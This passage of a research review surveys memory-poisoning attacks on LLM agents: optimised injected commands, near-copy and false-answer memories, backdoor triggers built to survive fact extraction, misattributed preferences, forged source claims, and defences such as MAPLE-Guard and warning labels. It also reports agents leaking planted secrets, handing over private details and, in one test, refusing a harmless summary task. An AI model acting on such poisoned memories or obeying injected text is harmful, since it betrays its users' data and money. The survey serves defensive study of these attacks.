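InjecMEM's overall retrieval rate is 46.5%, the mean of the three figures in its row, and the whole attack worked on 35.6% of questions. MemGPT, which searches its stored interactions by similarity, retrieved the page 37.2% of the time. The attack succeeded in 48.6% of those cases, or 18.1% overall. For MemGPT, Tian and colleagues reused the command they had optimised for MemoryOS, although MemGPT presents memories in a different format.

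A topic match wasn't enough to make the model obey. With the same anchor and a plainly worded command, the program retrieved the page almost as often, but the model never produced the target output. A model this small may lose track of an ordinary instruction in the middle of a long prompt.

The anchor's breadth mattered a good deal for retrieval over time. An ordinary paragraph about health did nearly as well on the first question but had almost disappeared from the results after fifty questions. This comparison is the study's closest test of topic labels, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the baseline paragraph also stated its keyword and the two anchors differ in length and number of subtopics. Isolating the keyword's effect would require testing the same passage with and without it. The MemGPT result suggests that the attack can work without topic segments, but the two systems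 differ in too many ways to show how much the segments add.

The retrieval rates may be higher than they would be in a busy system. After the injection, Tian and colleagues added conversations only from other domains, so the poisoned page had little new competition on its own subject apart from the test questions, which the agent also saved. The results changed little when they replaced the synthetic conversations with real ones from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. The first question retrieved the page in 64.7% of cases for health and 60.0% for finance. But these tests also left out other conversations on the target topic.

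The command is the more fragile part. A string optimised on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed completely on the 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Tian and colleagues then optimised one string on the 1.5- and 7-billion versions together. It succeeded in 36.8% of retrievals on the 3-billion version and 64.2% on the 14-billion version, neither of which had been used in the search. The same search would be hard to run against a model whose weights are secret. The researchers acknowledge that a memory system that rewrites messages before storing them would probably destroy such a string. A false claim in plain words could survive the rewriting.

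Tian and colleagues also screened retrieved pages with three detectors of injected instructions. The detectors reduced the retrieval rate only from 46.5% to between 35.2% and 39.1%. When set to stop the attack entirely, a filter that rejects improbable text also blocked 71.8% of harmless pages.

### How far similarity goes without tags

Piehl and colleagues attacked Mem0, which ranks its extracted facts by embedding similarity, and compared it with A-MEM. If a poisoned record is retrieved just as reliably from a store without tags, tags can't be the main weakness. The attacker can add memories through ordinary conversation but can't see the store's settings or what it returns.

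In one version of the attack, the attacker knows past conversations but not future questions. The attacker takes a legitimate memory and adds one or more close variants that contradict it, claim that nothing is known about the subject, or tell the model to deny it. Two other variants, a misspelled copy and the same words in random order, are deliberately meaningless. In the other version, the attacker knows a question in advance and adds a memory that repeats it with a false answer.

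With ten memories per question, Mem0 returned at least one injected memory for 98.2% to 99.8% of LoCoMo questions, depending on the attack. An attacker who can copy a legitimate memory or repeat the question therefore doesn't need a topic label to get an injected memory retrieved. In Tian and colleagues' test, the attacker knew only the subject and could place one record, which was retrieved much less often. A topic label could make more difference there, because the text alone often fails to match the query.

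These figures come from a heavily poisoned store. Even with only one false answer per test question, the false answers made up about a tenth of the memory. The percentages also count any injected memory, including those an attacker wrote for a different question.

The table shows the change in average F1 after each attack, with Llama 3.2 3B answering the questions.

| Injected memory | Mem0 | A-MEM |
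|---|---|---|
| Claim that nothing is known | −72.9% | −13.9% |
| Order always to deny the fact | −71.5% | −27.1% |
| Contradiction | −50.1% | −10.1% |
| Misspelled copy | −44.3% | −9.1% |
| Same words in random order | −38.4% | −6.3% |
| Question with a false answer, one copy | −44.1% | −40.2% |
| Question with a false answer, two copies | −53.0% | −46.8% |

Shuffled words lowered Mem0's F1 score by more than a third. They contain no false claims, but they can displace useful memories from the retrieved results. When Mem0 stores a new memory, a language model also compares it with similar older ones and can update or delete them, so a near copy may have led the model to alter or delete the original before anyone asked a question. The fall in F1 would include both effects.

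A-MEM had much smaller losses than Mem0 in the first five rows, but the comparison doesn't show whether its tags were the reason, because it tests whole systems, which also used different encoders. Piehl and colleagues suggest that structured notes and links may dilute an injected memory, but they also point to Mem0's updating and deleting, and their analysis of retrieval rates covers only Mem0. A-MEM's advantage did not last when the attacker knew the question. In the last two rows the systems lost similar amounts, and with Gemma 3 27B and two false answers per question, A-MEM lost more than Mem0 (61.6% against 53.6%).

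Retrieving more memories does not help against these attacks. On Mem0 without an attack, retrieving 20 memories instead of 10 increased the average F1 from 23.6 to 26.1. Under attack, retrieving 20 brought injected memories into the context for at least 99.8% of questions, and answers became slightly worse for all four attacks tested.

### How links and rewriting can spread poison

Links weaken the protection that an agent gets from ranking by similarity. A record about an unrelated subject normally stays out of the context, but a link from a matching record can bring it in. The linked record may be similar to the matching one but not to the query. For example, if note A's embedding is at 40 degrees to the query's and note X's is another 40 degrees further in the same direction, A has a cosine similarity of 0.77 to both the query and X, but X's similarity to the query is only 0.17.

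In the office assistant, A might describe how staff claim expenses after a business trip. X is an injected email telling staff to send receipts to an outside address. Someone asks the assistant to plan a trip to Lisbon, without mentioning receipts or claims. The program retrieves A as a useful match and then follows the link to X. A filter that screened only the direct matches would miss X, so a program that follows links needs to check linked records too.

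A broad anchor like the one in InjecMEM might be especially effective here, because a record near the middle of a topic is a candidate for links with many notes. The model that approves the links also reads the attacker's text and might follow an instruction in it. Piehl and colleagues say an attacker could use linking to favour false notes or hide correct ones, but they didn't compare A-MEM with links on and off under attack. Tian and colleagues didn't test A-MEM, so neither study measured how often a link returns a poisoned record that the query would have missed.

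Rewriting can do more lasting harm. Suppose that, after the email arrives, the model updates A's context description to mention that receipts now go to the outside address. A is a legitimate note with accurate original text and an old date, but one of its labels now contains the attacker's claim. If the system shows context descriptions to the reader model, the model sees the claim whenever A is retrieved, with or without a link. The claim also remains in A if an administrator later finds and deletes X.

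The new description can also change which queries retrieve A, provided the program encodes the note again. Xu and colleagues plotted the embeddings of two conversations and found tighter clusters in full A-MEM than in a version without links and rewriting. Rewriting is the more likely cause because links alone don't change a note's text, but two plots are thin evidence. If rewriting does make neighbouring notes more similar, a poisoned note could shift legitimate notes towards its own subject.

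A developer could limit this by keeping the original labels and storing any rewritten description separately, with a pointer to the note that prompted it. Deleting that note would then also undo its changes. The developer could also let only notes from trusted sources trigger rewriting.

### MAPLE-Guard: checks on each path

In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a defence against what they call memory-link poisoning. They study groups of agents with private and shared memories. A link forms whenever an agent writes or retrieves a memory, moves one from private to shared storage, or reuses one from another agent, whereas A-MEM's links connect notes. The difficulty is similar, since a poisoned item can reach an agent that never interacted with the attacker.

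MAPLE-Guard places a check at each of these four points. The first three use a risk score between 0 and 1, which fixed rules calculate without a language model by adding up eight weighted signals. The memory's source and transfer history account for 0.44 of the total weight. Other signals include instructions, claims that the memory has already been validated, and suspicious trigger phrases. The risk limit is stricter for moving a memory to shared storage (0.34) than for retrieving it (0.48), because a mistake in shared storage exposes every agent. The fourth check confirms that the memory is active and that the receiving agent may use it. A memory derived from an untrusted one inherits part of its risk. This rule would also be sensible for rewritten notes in A-MEM.

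The main tests used eight agents, three of them controlled by the attacker, over three rounds of discussion. Xiong and colleagues report the share of tasks the group completed correctly and the share of honest agents' final outputs that failed the task after retrieving poisoned memory. Against MINJA on exam questions, with a Qwen3.5 model, the guard raised the share of correct tasks from 46.7% to 89.5% and cut the share of failures after retrieving poisoned memory from 51.4% to 0.3%. With Gemma 4 31B, correct tasks rose from 22.0% to only 56.2%. On one benchmark of attacks through tools, more than half of the honest Gemma agents' outputs still failed after retrieving poisoned memory. PIGuard, a detector that only screens retrieved text, did considerably better on that benchmark.

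One experiment isolates the value of checking several paths. On a test of action selection from the AppWorld benchmark, Xiong and colleagues compared the full guard with a version that used the same risk score but acted only at retrieval. The full guard got 88.4% of tasks correct with 0.1% harmful retrievals, compared with 65.0% and 21.6% for the retrieval check alone. When they removed one check at a time on a different benchmark, the check on moving memories to shared storage mattered most. Without it, correct tasks fell from 73.6% to 60.0%.

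When there was no attack, accuracy with the guard fell by only about 1.5 points in three of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, and rose in the other seven. The guard makes no additional model calls.

However, these results depend on information that a deployed system may not have. After each task, the guard adjusts its trust in the memories the agents used based on whether the answer was correct, which the experiments determined from the benchmark's answer key. Without this feedback, the share of AppWorld tasks completed correctly fell from 88.4% to 67.7%, and harmful retrievals rose from 0.1% to 16.3%. One of the eight signals also looks for text that ties an answer to options A to E, which is useful only for multiple-choice questions. The guard also helped much less in larger groups. With 50 agents in a random network, it reduced harmful retrievals only from 24.3% to 21.8%.

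## What happens when injected text is stored as a key fact or a user preference?

Importance scores and topic tags affect whether a system retrieves a record. Storing a key fact also changes the text the reader model receives, because many systems keep the fact and discard the text it came from. A sentence from a stranger's email can then return months later as a short statement about the user, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it.

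### How Mem0 extracts facts

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-phase process. In the extraction phase, which runs after each exchange between user and assistant, a language model receives the new pair of messages, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the whole conversation. The model writes a list of short facts from the new pair and uses the rest only for context.

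In the update phase, the program uses embeddings to find the ten stored memories most similar to each new fact. The model compares them with the new fact and chooses one of four operations. The examples below are invented.

| New fact | Similar stored memory | Operation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is vegetarian | None about diet | ADD | The program stores the new fact |
| User is vegetarian and avoids dairy | User is vegetarian | UPDATE | The stored memory gains the detail |
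| User eats meat again | User is vegetarian | DELETE | The stored memory disappears |
| User doesn't eat meat | User is vegetarian | NOOP (no operation) | Nothing changes |

In the update phase, the model may delete a true fact because a false one contradicts it. Suppose the office assistant has stored that Halden Supplies invoices fall due after 30 days. If a fraudulent email gives 14 days, the model may choose DELETE for the old terms, which leaves no conflict in the store that might make someone suspicious. Chhikara and colleagues also built a version that stores facts as a graph and marks outdated relations as invalid instead of removing them, so an administrator could still find the old terms.

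The company has since dropped updates and deletions. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) presents a version that makes a single model call and only adds facts. The company says it made the change for accuracy, because overwriting sometimes erased important details. In its own tests, the score on LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, rose from 67.8 to 94.4, though the retrieval method changed at the same time. According to Mem0's *Platform*, a migration guide for customers, old and new facts are now both kept, and the ranking is supposed to favour current information.

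This change protects against some attacks but may make others easier. A false fact can no longer delete the true one, but the false fact now also remains stored after the user corrects it. The new version also gives facts stated by the assistant the same weight as facts stated by the user, whereas the old version often ignored them. This is useful when the assistant has just booked a flight, but an assistant that summarises a fraudulent email repeats its claims, and the extraction model could store them from the summary.

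### What facts do for ordinary retrieval

Developers have good reasons to extract facts. For *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 questions about long chat histories and used them to compare ways of indexing memory. Each record has a key, which the encoder turns into an embedding, and a value, which the reader model receives. In the tests below, each history had 500 sessions, and each value was one user message with the assistant's reply. Recall is the share of the relevant exchanges that the program found.

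| Key | Recall, top 5 | Recall, top 10 | GPT-4o accuracy, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 58.2% | 69.2% | 67.0% |
| Facts | 53.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| Keyphrases | 28.2% | 39.2% | 48.9% |
| Text and facts | 64.4% | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| Text and keyphrases | 47.8% | 63.6% | 65.2% |

Facts worked best when added to the text. Across all of Wu and colleagues' tests, including some that stored whole sessions, adding facts to the key raised recall by 9.4% and accuracy by 5.4% compared with using the text alone. Keyphrases, which resemble A-MEM's keywords, made retrieval of single exchanges worse and changed little for whole sessions.

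Replacing the text with extracted facts generally made the reader model's answers less accurate because details were missing. Questions that combine several sessions were the exception. Wu and colleagues suspect that extraction helps there by putting the same kind of information from every session into the same simple form.

They didn't test attacks, but nothing in the method favours true facts over false ones, so an injected claim should become easier to find too. Their best design differs from Mem0 in a way that matters for security, because it uses the fact only to find the exchange and still gives the reader model the original words, whereas Mem0 returns the fact itself.

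### One sentence on its way into memory

Suppose an email from Halden Supplies contains the sentence "Most customers find it easiest to pay through our online portal, at least for smaller invoices." The user asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail. If the extraction model makes a mistake, the sentence might change as follows.

| Stage | Text | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Most customers find it easiest to pay through our online portal, at least for smaller invoices. | Nothing |
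| Assistant's summary | Halden Supplies recommends paying through its online portal. | "Most customers", "smaller invoices" |
| Stored fact | User prefers to pay Halden Supplies through its online portal. | The supplier as the source of the advice |
| Later prompt | The same fact, in a list of the user's preferences | The email and the occasion |

Extraction has removed the speaker, the hedging and the context. A reader of the email could see that the supplier has an interest in the advice and check the sender's address, but neither is possible from the stored fact.

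The word "prefers" also gives the sentence authority it didn't have before, because an assistant is supposed to follow the user's preferences but has little reason to follow a supplier's advice. If the portal belongs to a fraudster, the assistant may use it the next time someone says "pay the Halden invoice", as if the user had chosen it.

### The role grounding study

In *Is it my preference?*, Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often memory systems make this mistake when agents read each other's posts. They simulated a social platform like Moltbook, where some agents now exchange experience. The attacker's agent publishes a post recommending a tool. In the post, the agent truthfully says that its owner prefers the tool, and quotes a conversation in which the owner appears only as "user".

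In agent A's own conversations, "user" means A's owner, the person A serves, but in a conversation quoted from agent B, it means B's owner. The attack works when A's memory system keeps the word "user" but drops the information that the conversation was B's. The system then records the preference of B's owner as a preference of A's owner. Bu and colleagues call this a failure of role grounding, the step that connects a role name to a person.

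They tested five memory systems with six models. After reading the posts, the agents handled 500 requests, each with a choice of several tools that they would otherwise have picked about equally often. The agents chose the attacker's tool in 92.4% of cases on average.

A second version of the attack also planted a preference for more accurate results. According to its description, the tool could provide them if given a private detail, such as a phone number or the key to a paid online service. The agents chose the tool and handed over the detail in 69.6% of cases on average.

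To find out where the error occurs, Bu and colleagues followed 125 attack posts through Mem0, A-MEM and a third system, Hindsight. They sorted the entries that contained the attacker's preference into three categories:

- Direct misattribution: the entry assigns the preference to the agent's own user and doesn't mention the attacker.
- Ambiguous attribution: the entry mentions the attacker, for instance as the one who reported the preference, but still assigns it to the agent's own user.
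- Correct attribution: the entry assigns the preference to the attacker's agent or its owner.

Two language models proposed and checked these labels, and people settled the disagreements. The table gives each category's share of the stored and retrieved entries, and the share of requests for which the agent chose the attacker's tool after retrieving an entry in that category.

| System | Measure | Direct | Ambiguous | Correct |
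|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Stored | 78.1% | 3.6% | 18.3% |
| Mem0 | Retrieved | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Attack success | 95.0% | – | – |
| A-MEM | Stored | 75.7% | 15.8% | 8.6% |
| A-MEM | Retrieved | 50.8% | 27.2% | 22.0% |
| A-MEM | Attack success | 95.6% | 90.0% | 9.1% |
| Hindsight | Stored | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Hindsight | Retrieved | 75.5% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Hindsight | Attack success | 92.7% | – | 8.5% |

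With correctly attributed entries, the attack succeeded in about 9% of cases, roughly what chance would give with ten tools. The agents therefore followed a recommendation when the entry presented it as their own user's wish, not whenever they found one in memory. Mentioning the attacker helped very little if the entry still attributed the preference to the wrong person, as A-MEM's 90.0% shows.

Mem0 stored some correct entries but never retrieved any of them. Bu and colleagues don't test why, and say only that the results depend on the query and the retrieval method. One possible reason is that a plain statement about the user's favourite weather tool matches a request for a forecast better than a statement that also describes a stranger and the stranger's agent.

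The counting method may exaggerate the contrast. Each stored entry counts once, but a retrieved entry counts each time a request returns it, so a few high-ranking entries can dominate the retrieval figure. This could also explain why correct entries made up 1% of Hindsight's store but almost a quarter of its results.

### Evidence that the error arises at storage

Bu and colleagues conclude that the systems attribute the preference to the wrong person when they form the memory. As part of their evidence, they instructed each system to add a field to every new entry saying whether "user" referred to the system's own owner or to someone else. Mem0 recorded its own owner in 92.4% of entries, and the other two systems did so in every entry.

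The probe is weaker evidence than it looks. The model fills in the field while it writes the entry, so the answer may just follow from the wording it has chosen. A-MEM's answers also fit poorly with the main test, where 8.6% of its entries were correct. The extra question may have changed how the system read the posts.

Bu and colleagues' test of a defence is more convincing. They left the posts unchanged but added a short reminder before each memory update, which a program filled in from the platform's own data. The reminder named the current user and the publisher, and explained that "user" or "owner" in the post referred to people in the publisher's conversations.

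| System | Attack success without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.2% | 6.4% |
| LangMem | 97.6% | 11.8% |
| Mem0 | 98.4% | 54.6% |
| Hindsight | 79.6% | 31.8% |
| MemOS | 98.8% | 57.3% |

Since the reminder applied when the systems formed their memories, the large drop suggests much of the error arises at that stage. The test was small, with one model, one run and 110 requests for each system. It also leaves more than half of the attacks on Mem0 and MemOS unexplained.

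It is less clear which feature of the posts causes the confusion. When Bu and colleagues removed the quoted conversation, Mem0 attributed 95.2% of entries correctly. But when they replaced the conversation with a task brief, a feedback report or a repost of the owner's notes, the attack on Mem0 succeeded in at least 97% of cases. They didn't report how Mem0 attributed the preferences in those formats, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

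Every post in these experiments also had a source field identifying its publisher, which stayed attached during storage and retrieval. The field was correct but didn't prevent the error, because a publisher may be writing about someone else's preferences.

### Sleeper memory poisoning

Pulipaka and colleagues studied a more direct attack than the posts in the role grounding study, which make no false claim about the victim's user. In their attack, a document contains an instruction to save an invented fact about the user. They call this sleeper memory poisoning because the fact can go unused for many sessions before it affects anything.

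The attacker can reuse one instruction template across documents, whatever claim each one carries. The template came from an automated search in which one language model proposed a version, another explained why it had failed on particular examples, and the first revised it. An optional second search reworded the claim to bring its embedding closer to those of likely future questions, while a model rejected any version that changed the meaning.

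Pulipaka and colleagues then tested 700 combinations of a document and a claim, with documents ranging from news articles to legal filings and code. In 500 cases, the claim concerned the user's preferences, the user's beliefs, or how the assistant should behave in conversation. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as always uploading exported files to an outside address. The table shows how often each model's assistant stored the claim, both when the model managed its own memory and when a separate manager similar to Mem0 managed it.

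| Model | Preferences and beliefs, own memory | Preferences and beliefs, separate manager | Actions, own memory | Actions, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
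| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

Pulipaka and colleagues summarize the results as more than 97% for GPT-5.4 and more than 99% for GPT-5.5. Both figures apply only when the model manages its own memory, and the GPT-5.5 figure excludes claims about actions. The wording of the attack mattered a great deal. When the attacker merely placed the claim in a fake user review, GPT-5.5 stored a preference or belief in only 4.2% of cases.

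*Hidden in Memory* also reports that once a poisoned record about an agent's actions was in the context of a related task, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of cases. The abstract and detailed results present this figure as a measure of use, although the introduction calls it a retrieval rate. The actual retrieval rate was 94–98% for related tasks and 13–18% for unrelated ones.

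The end-to-end rate for claims about actions was at most 66% on related tasks and as low as 3% for one model. That model, probably Claude Sonnet 4.6, stored very few such claims. Pulipaka and colleagues observe that poisoned records worked best when they resembled useful background, such as a preference or a workflow requirement. The agent could then follow the record and still appear to be completing the task.

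They also tried to stop the assistant from storing the claims. A simple warning in the system prompt barely helped GPT-5.5, which still stored 94.6% of the preferences and beliefs. Marking outside content with tags and telling the model not to form memories from it reduced this to 4.6%, but GPT-5.4 still stored 69.6%. A warning refined by an automated search reduced storage to 6.2% or less for all six models. But when the attacker optimised the template against that warning, Kimi K2.6 stored 64.6%.

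### Does extraction filter attacks out?

The lower storage rates with a separate manager suggest that extraction discards some hostile text. *MemPoison: Bypassing Selective Memory Mechanisms to Plant Backdoors in LLM Agents* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by comparing a store that saves every message word for word with A-MEM, LangMem and Mem0, which select and rewrite what they save. (An unrelated 2026 attack paper is also called MemPoison.)

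Most of the attacks tested aim to plant a backdoor, a false claim that should return only when a later query contains a particular trigger phrase. Each agent started with 2,000 legitimate records, and the attacker usually added one. Injection success is the share of attempts in which both the trigger and the claim entered the store. Attack success is the share of queries containing the trigger whose answers followed the claim. The results below are for a personal assistant.

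| Attack | Word for word: injection | Word for word: attack | Mem0: injection | Mem0: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim without a trigger | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 100% | 72% | 57% | 2% |
| MINJA | 100% | 45% | 17% | 3% |
| Trigger placed beside the claim | 100% | 91% | 50% | 0% |
| Trigger built into the claim (MemPoison) | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

Extraction nearly eliminated the older attacks. According to Wang and colleagues, triggers fail because the extraction model may drop a trigger that seems meaningless, store it in a separate record from the claim, or reword it so that it no longer matches the query. MINJA relies on a chain of reasoning instead of a trigger, and extraction can cut the chain or spread it over several records.

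But the first row of the table shows that extraction didn't recognise hostile content. Mem0 stored the plain false claim in 97% of attempts, and the rate was 87–100% across all three memory systems and three kinds of agent. An extraction model keeps what seems worth remembering, which can include false claims as easily as true ones. The attack success rates of zero don't mean that such claims are harmless, because Wang and colleagues measured success on queries containing the trigger, which these claims lacked. The test therefore gives little evidence about how the agents would answer questions on the claim's own subject.

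MemPoison was designed to survive each kind of failure. A language model writes the trigger and the claim into one sentence in which each depends on the other, so that extraction keeps them together. An automated search makes the trigger resemble the name of a person, place or organisation, because models tend to copy names exactly when they rewrite text. The search also looks for a trigger that gives all texts containing it similar embeddings, far from those of ordinary records.

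Without the linking sentence from the first step, half of the injections still entered the personal assistant's Mem0 store, but the poisoned record never ranked first and the attack success rate was zero. Without the name-like trigger, the attack success rate fell to 68%. Three-token triggers worked best because models reworded longer ones more often.

When Wang and colleagues had other language models paraphrase every record before storage and every query before retrieval, the attack still succeeded in 77–89% of cases. The success rate also stayed at 90% or more after forty further rounds of ordinary conversation, during which the memory system merged, updated or forgot records.

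These success rates from Wang and colleagues assume that a later query contains the trigger. Few users would type it by chance, so the attacker has to either send the query or place the trigger in something the user asks the agent to read. The researchers argue that both are feasible.

The attack's success also depended heavily on which model decided what to store. Wang and colleagues tested HERMES, an agent that writes its own memory, by presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's preference. With GPT-5.4, the agent stored it in 83% of attempts and acted on it in 71%. With Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 20% and 12%. But when a separate system managed the memory and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions, the attack succeeded in 88% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at refusing to store a suspicious claim than at rejecting one already in memory.

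### What extraction removes and what it leaves

Extraction protects an agent fairly well against attacks that need exact wording, such as the older triggers in Wang and colleagues' tests and probably the optimised command in InjecMEM. To get past it, an attacker has to write something that looks like an ordinary fact.

That hardly hinders attackers who only want to plant a false preference, and extraction may even help them. The instruction that led the assistant to save the claim need not be stored, so a later scan of the records for commands may find nothing suspicious. The stored sentence is short and gives an administrator little to check. If it also names the wrong person, as most entries in the role grounding study did, the text gives neither the administrator nor the reader model any sign that an outsider was involved.

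Nobody seems to have measured this second effect in isolation. Doing so would require giving the same reader model the same false claim twice, once as an extracted fact and once in its original words with the speaker identified. Bu and colleagues come closest with A-MEM, where attack success was 95.6% for directly misattributed entries and 9.1% for correct ones. But the memory system determined which posts fell into each category, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

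A developer could use the design that worked best for Wu and colleagues, with facts in the key and the original exchange as the value. The reader model would then receive a record of who said what, and how cautiously, but also any injected instruction that extraction might have removed. The developer could instead store only the fact and add a required field for the person it concerns, with "unknown" allowed. The reminder that Bu and colleagues tested included a similar rule, and the results for Mem0 and MemOS suggest that a language model would still fill in this field wrongly quite often.

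## Does the label on a retrieved memory change whether the model acts on it?

A label can help bring a record into the context, as importance scores and topic tags do (a retrieval effect). It can also change what the reader model does with the record once it is there (a reader effect).

Suppose a poisoned record is retrieved for 20% of queries and the model acts on it in half of those cases, so the attack succeeds 10% of the time. A label could raise this to 20% either by doubling the retrieval rate or by making the model act on the record every time it reads it. A developer can fix the first problem in the ranking formula, but the second requires changing what the model sees or what it is allowed to do.

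To measure a reader effect, a researcher has to put the same record in the context every time and change only its label. If the program selects the records itself, the label may also change which ones the model sees, and the result mixes the two effects. Some fields can have only one of these effects. In the office assistant's records, the importance score counts towards the ranking, but the reader model never sees it, so it can't have a reader effect. Trust labels that only lower a record's rank also work through retrieval alone.

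### Why a model may obey a memory

The model receives instructions and memories as one sequence of tokens, so it has to infer a sentence's authority from the wording, the position and any stated source. The markers that the program places between them, such as the one that opens the user's turn, are also tokens. Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, attributes some successful attacks to role confusion, in which a model judges a text's source by who it sounds like.

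A memory often looks authoritative for three reasons. It may be a plain statement about the user, many assistants copy it into the system prompt next to the developer's instructions, and its source is usually missing.

Models may treat a memory as more reliable than the document it came from, as Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to do in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The cause could be the memory's rewording, its position or its lack of a source, and a label could in principle compensate for any of these.

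### Warning labels on incoming messages

*The Envelope Layer*, a single-author preprint, reports the largest of these label tests. It labeled incoming messages rather than memory records, but it also tested whether a model treats a text differently when the program labels the text with its source.

The messages arrived through A2A (Agent-to-Agent), a protocol that lets one agent send tasks to another. The attacker's agent asked the target to install a new tool in one message and to use it in the next. The tool would have let the attacker run commands on the target's machine and read a decoy file planted there to stand in for the secret.

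Han tested three agent programs, HERMES, OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude Code, each on five models from Chinese companies, so Claude Code was not running on Claude. Han sorted the runs into four outcomes: the model refused, the model carried out only part of the request, the agent's software blocked the request, or the secret leaked. A language model judged every run twice, and people settled the 7.6% of cases in which its verdicts differed. The main measure, called the compliance rate here, is the share of runs in which the model did not refuse, including those the software blocked.

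The weak label was one line stating that the message had arrived through A2A. The strong label identified the sender as a remote agent, marked the message as untrusted, and included instructions not to follow any instructions in the message or reveal secrets. A matching rule in the system prompt repeated the warning. The table shows results for the two programs that Han also tested without a label, with 100 runs in each cell.

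| Agent | Measure | No label | Weak label | Strong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Compliance | 84% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenClaw | Secret leaked | 73% | 49% | 18% |
| Claude Code | Compliance | 74% | 42% | 13% |
| Claude Code | Secret leaked | 68% | 32% | 2% |

The strong label lowered compliance by 56 percentage points on OpenClaw and 61 on Claude Code. The weak label lowered it about a quarter as much on OpenClaw and half as much on Claude Code. HERMES has the strong label built in, and its compliance rate was 34% with that label and 72% with the weak one.

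The weak label is closer to a source field in a memory schema because it states only a channel. The strong label combines a source, a judgment of trust, a direct order and a rule in the system prompt. Han didn't test these parts separately, so the order may account for most of the strong label's effect. A developer who shows the model only "source: email, outside sender" can probably expect a result closer to the weak label's.

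Compliance depended as much on the language model as on the label. With the strong label, compliance across the three programs was 0% for GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-max, 10% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 53% for MiniMax-M3 and 62% for Kimi-K2.7-Code.

### When the message contains a false source claim

The main experiment had 1,200 runs and crossed two factors, the strength of the label and whether the message contained a false claim about its source. In half of the runs, the attacker put one line at the top of the message claiming that it came directly from the user, so the model read two conflicting statements about the source, one from the program and one from the attacker. The table shows compliance rates, with the mean of the three programs in the last row.

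| Agent | Weak label, no claim | Weak label, false claim | Strong label, no claim | Strong label, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42% | 49% | 13% | 52% |
| OpenClaw | 69% | 86% | 28% | 23% |
| HERMES | 72% | 71% | 34% | 52% |
| All three | 61% | 69% | 25% | 42% |

Overall, the strong label still helped against a forged message, but less than against a message without the false claim. Han measures this reduction with an odds ratio, where the odds of compliance are the number of runs in which the model complied divided by the number in which it refused. In the last row, the false claim multiplies these odds by about 1.4 under the weak label and 2.2 under the strong one, so its effect is about 1.6 times as large under the strong label. Han's statistical model, which also accounts for the agent program and the language model, estimates this ratio at 2.10 (95% confidence interval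 1.11 to 3.98, p = 0.022).

The results behind this average vary widely. On Claude Code, the false claim eliminated the strong label's advantage over the weak one. On OpenClaw, it made no clear difference under the strong label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Claude Code went from 10% to 85%, though each figure comes from only 20 runs. Han suggests that the difference between the programs is due to how each assembles the context, but they differ in several respects. The labels also differed slightly, because the slot for the sender's name contained "user" on OpenClaw and "remote-agent" on Claude Code.

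The forgery was also simple, and the attacker didn't adapt it to the label. Han didn't test forged messages without a label, so the experiment can't show how much the strong label helps against them compared with no label.

A memory record could contain the same kind of conflict. The program might fill in the source field as "email, outside sender", while an attacker writes in the record's text that it came from the user. The model receives both as text and has to decide which is correct.

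### How far to trust these numbers

Han ran the unlabelled, weak-label and strong-label tests at different times, and results can drift over time. In an earlier paper, Han tested OpenClaw without an added label, and the secret leaked in 35% of runs. In the new test, it leaked in 73%. An unannounced update to one of the models or different limits on output length could have caused the change.

To check for drift, Han alternated 120 unlabelled and weakly labelled runs within one day. The weak label lowered compliance by 10 points on OpenClaw and 17 on Claude Code, but neither difference was statistically significant, so the label's benefit is uncertain. This check didn't include the strong label. Between the two papers, OpenClaw's compliance without an added label rose by 23 points. That is less than half of the strong label's effect, so drift on that scale could not explain the whole effect.

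The 800 control runs consisted of these 120, the 200 unlabelled runs in the first table, and 480 runs that tested whether the strong label interferes with harmless requests from another agent. In one task, the agent read a file of notes and summarised it. In the other, it added a simple calculator to its list of tools. OpenClaw completed every task with and without the label. Claude Code's results for the calculator task varied widely:

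| Model on Claude Code | Completed, no label | Completed, strong label |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 95% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 100% | 100% |

GLM-5.3 refused every time. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent's own protection for sensitive files stopped 17 of the 20 runs. GLM-5.3's refusals are hard to call mistakes, because the attack also began with a request to install a tool, and the label included a warning not to follow instructions in such messages. On the summary task, GLM-5.3's success rate on Claude Code fell from 100% to 75%, mostly because it objected that it couldn't verify the sender. That objection is less reasonable and shows the downside of a blanket warning.

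### A warning on the memory itself

Only one experiment in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) put a warning label on memory. It used HERMES with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the same request to install a tool. With a clean memory, the model refused in all 20 runs. When Han gave the agent the memory of a successful attack, taken from HERMES running on a different model, the secret leaked in 7 of 20 runs. When Han also marked the agent's memory with a warning about malicious content, the model again refused in all 20.

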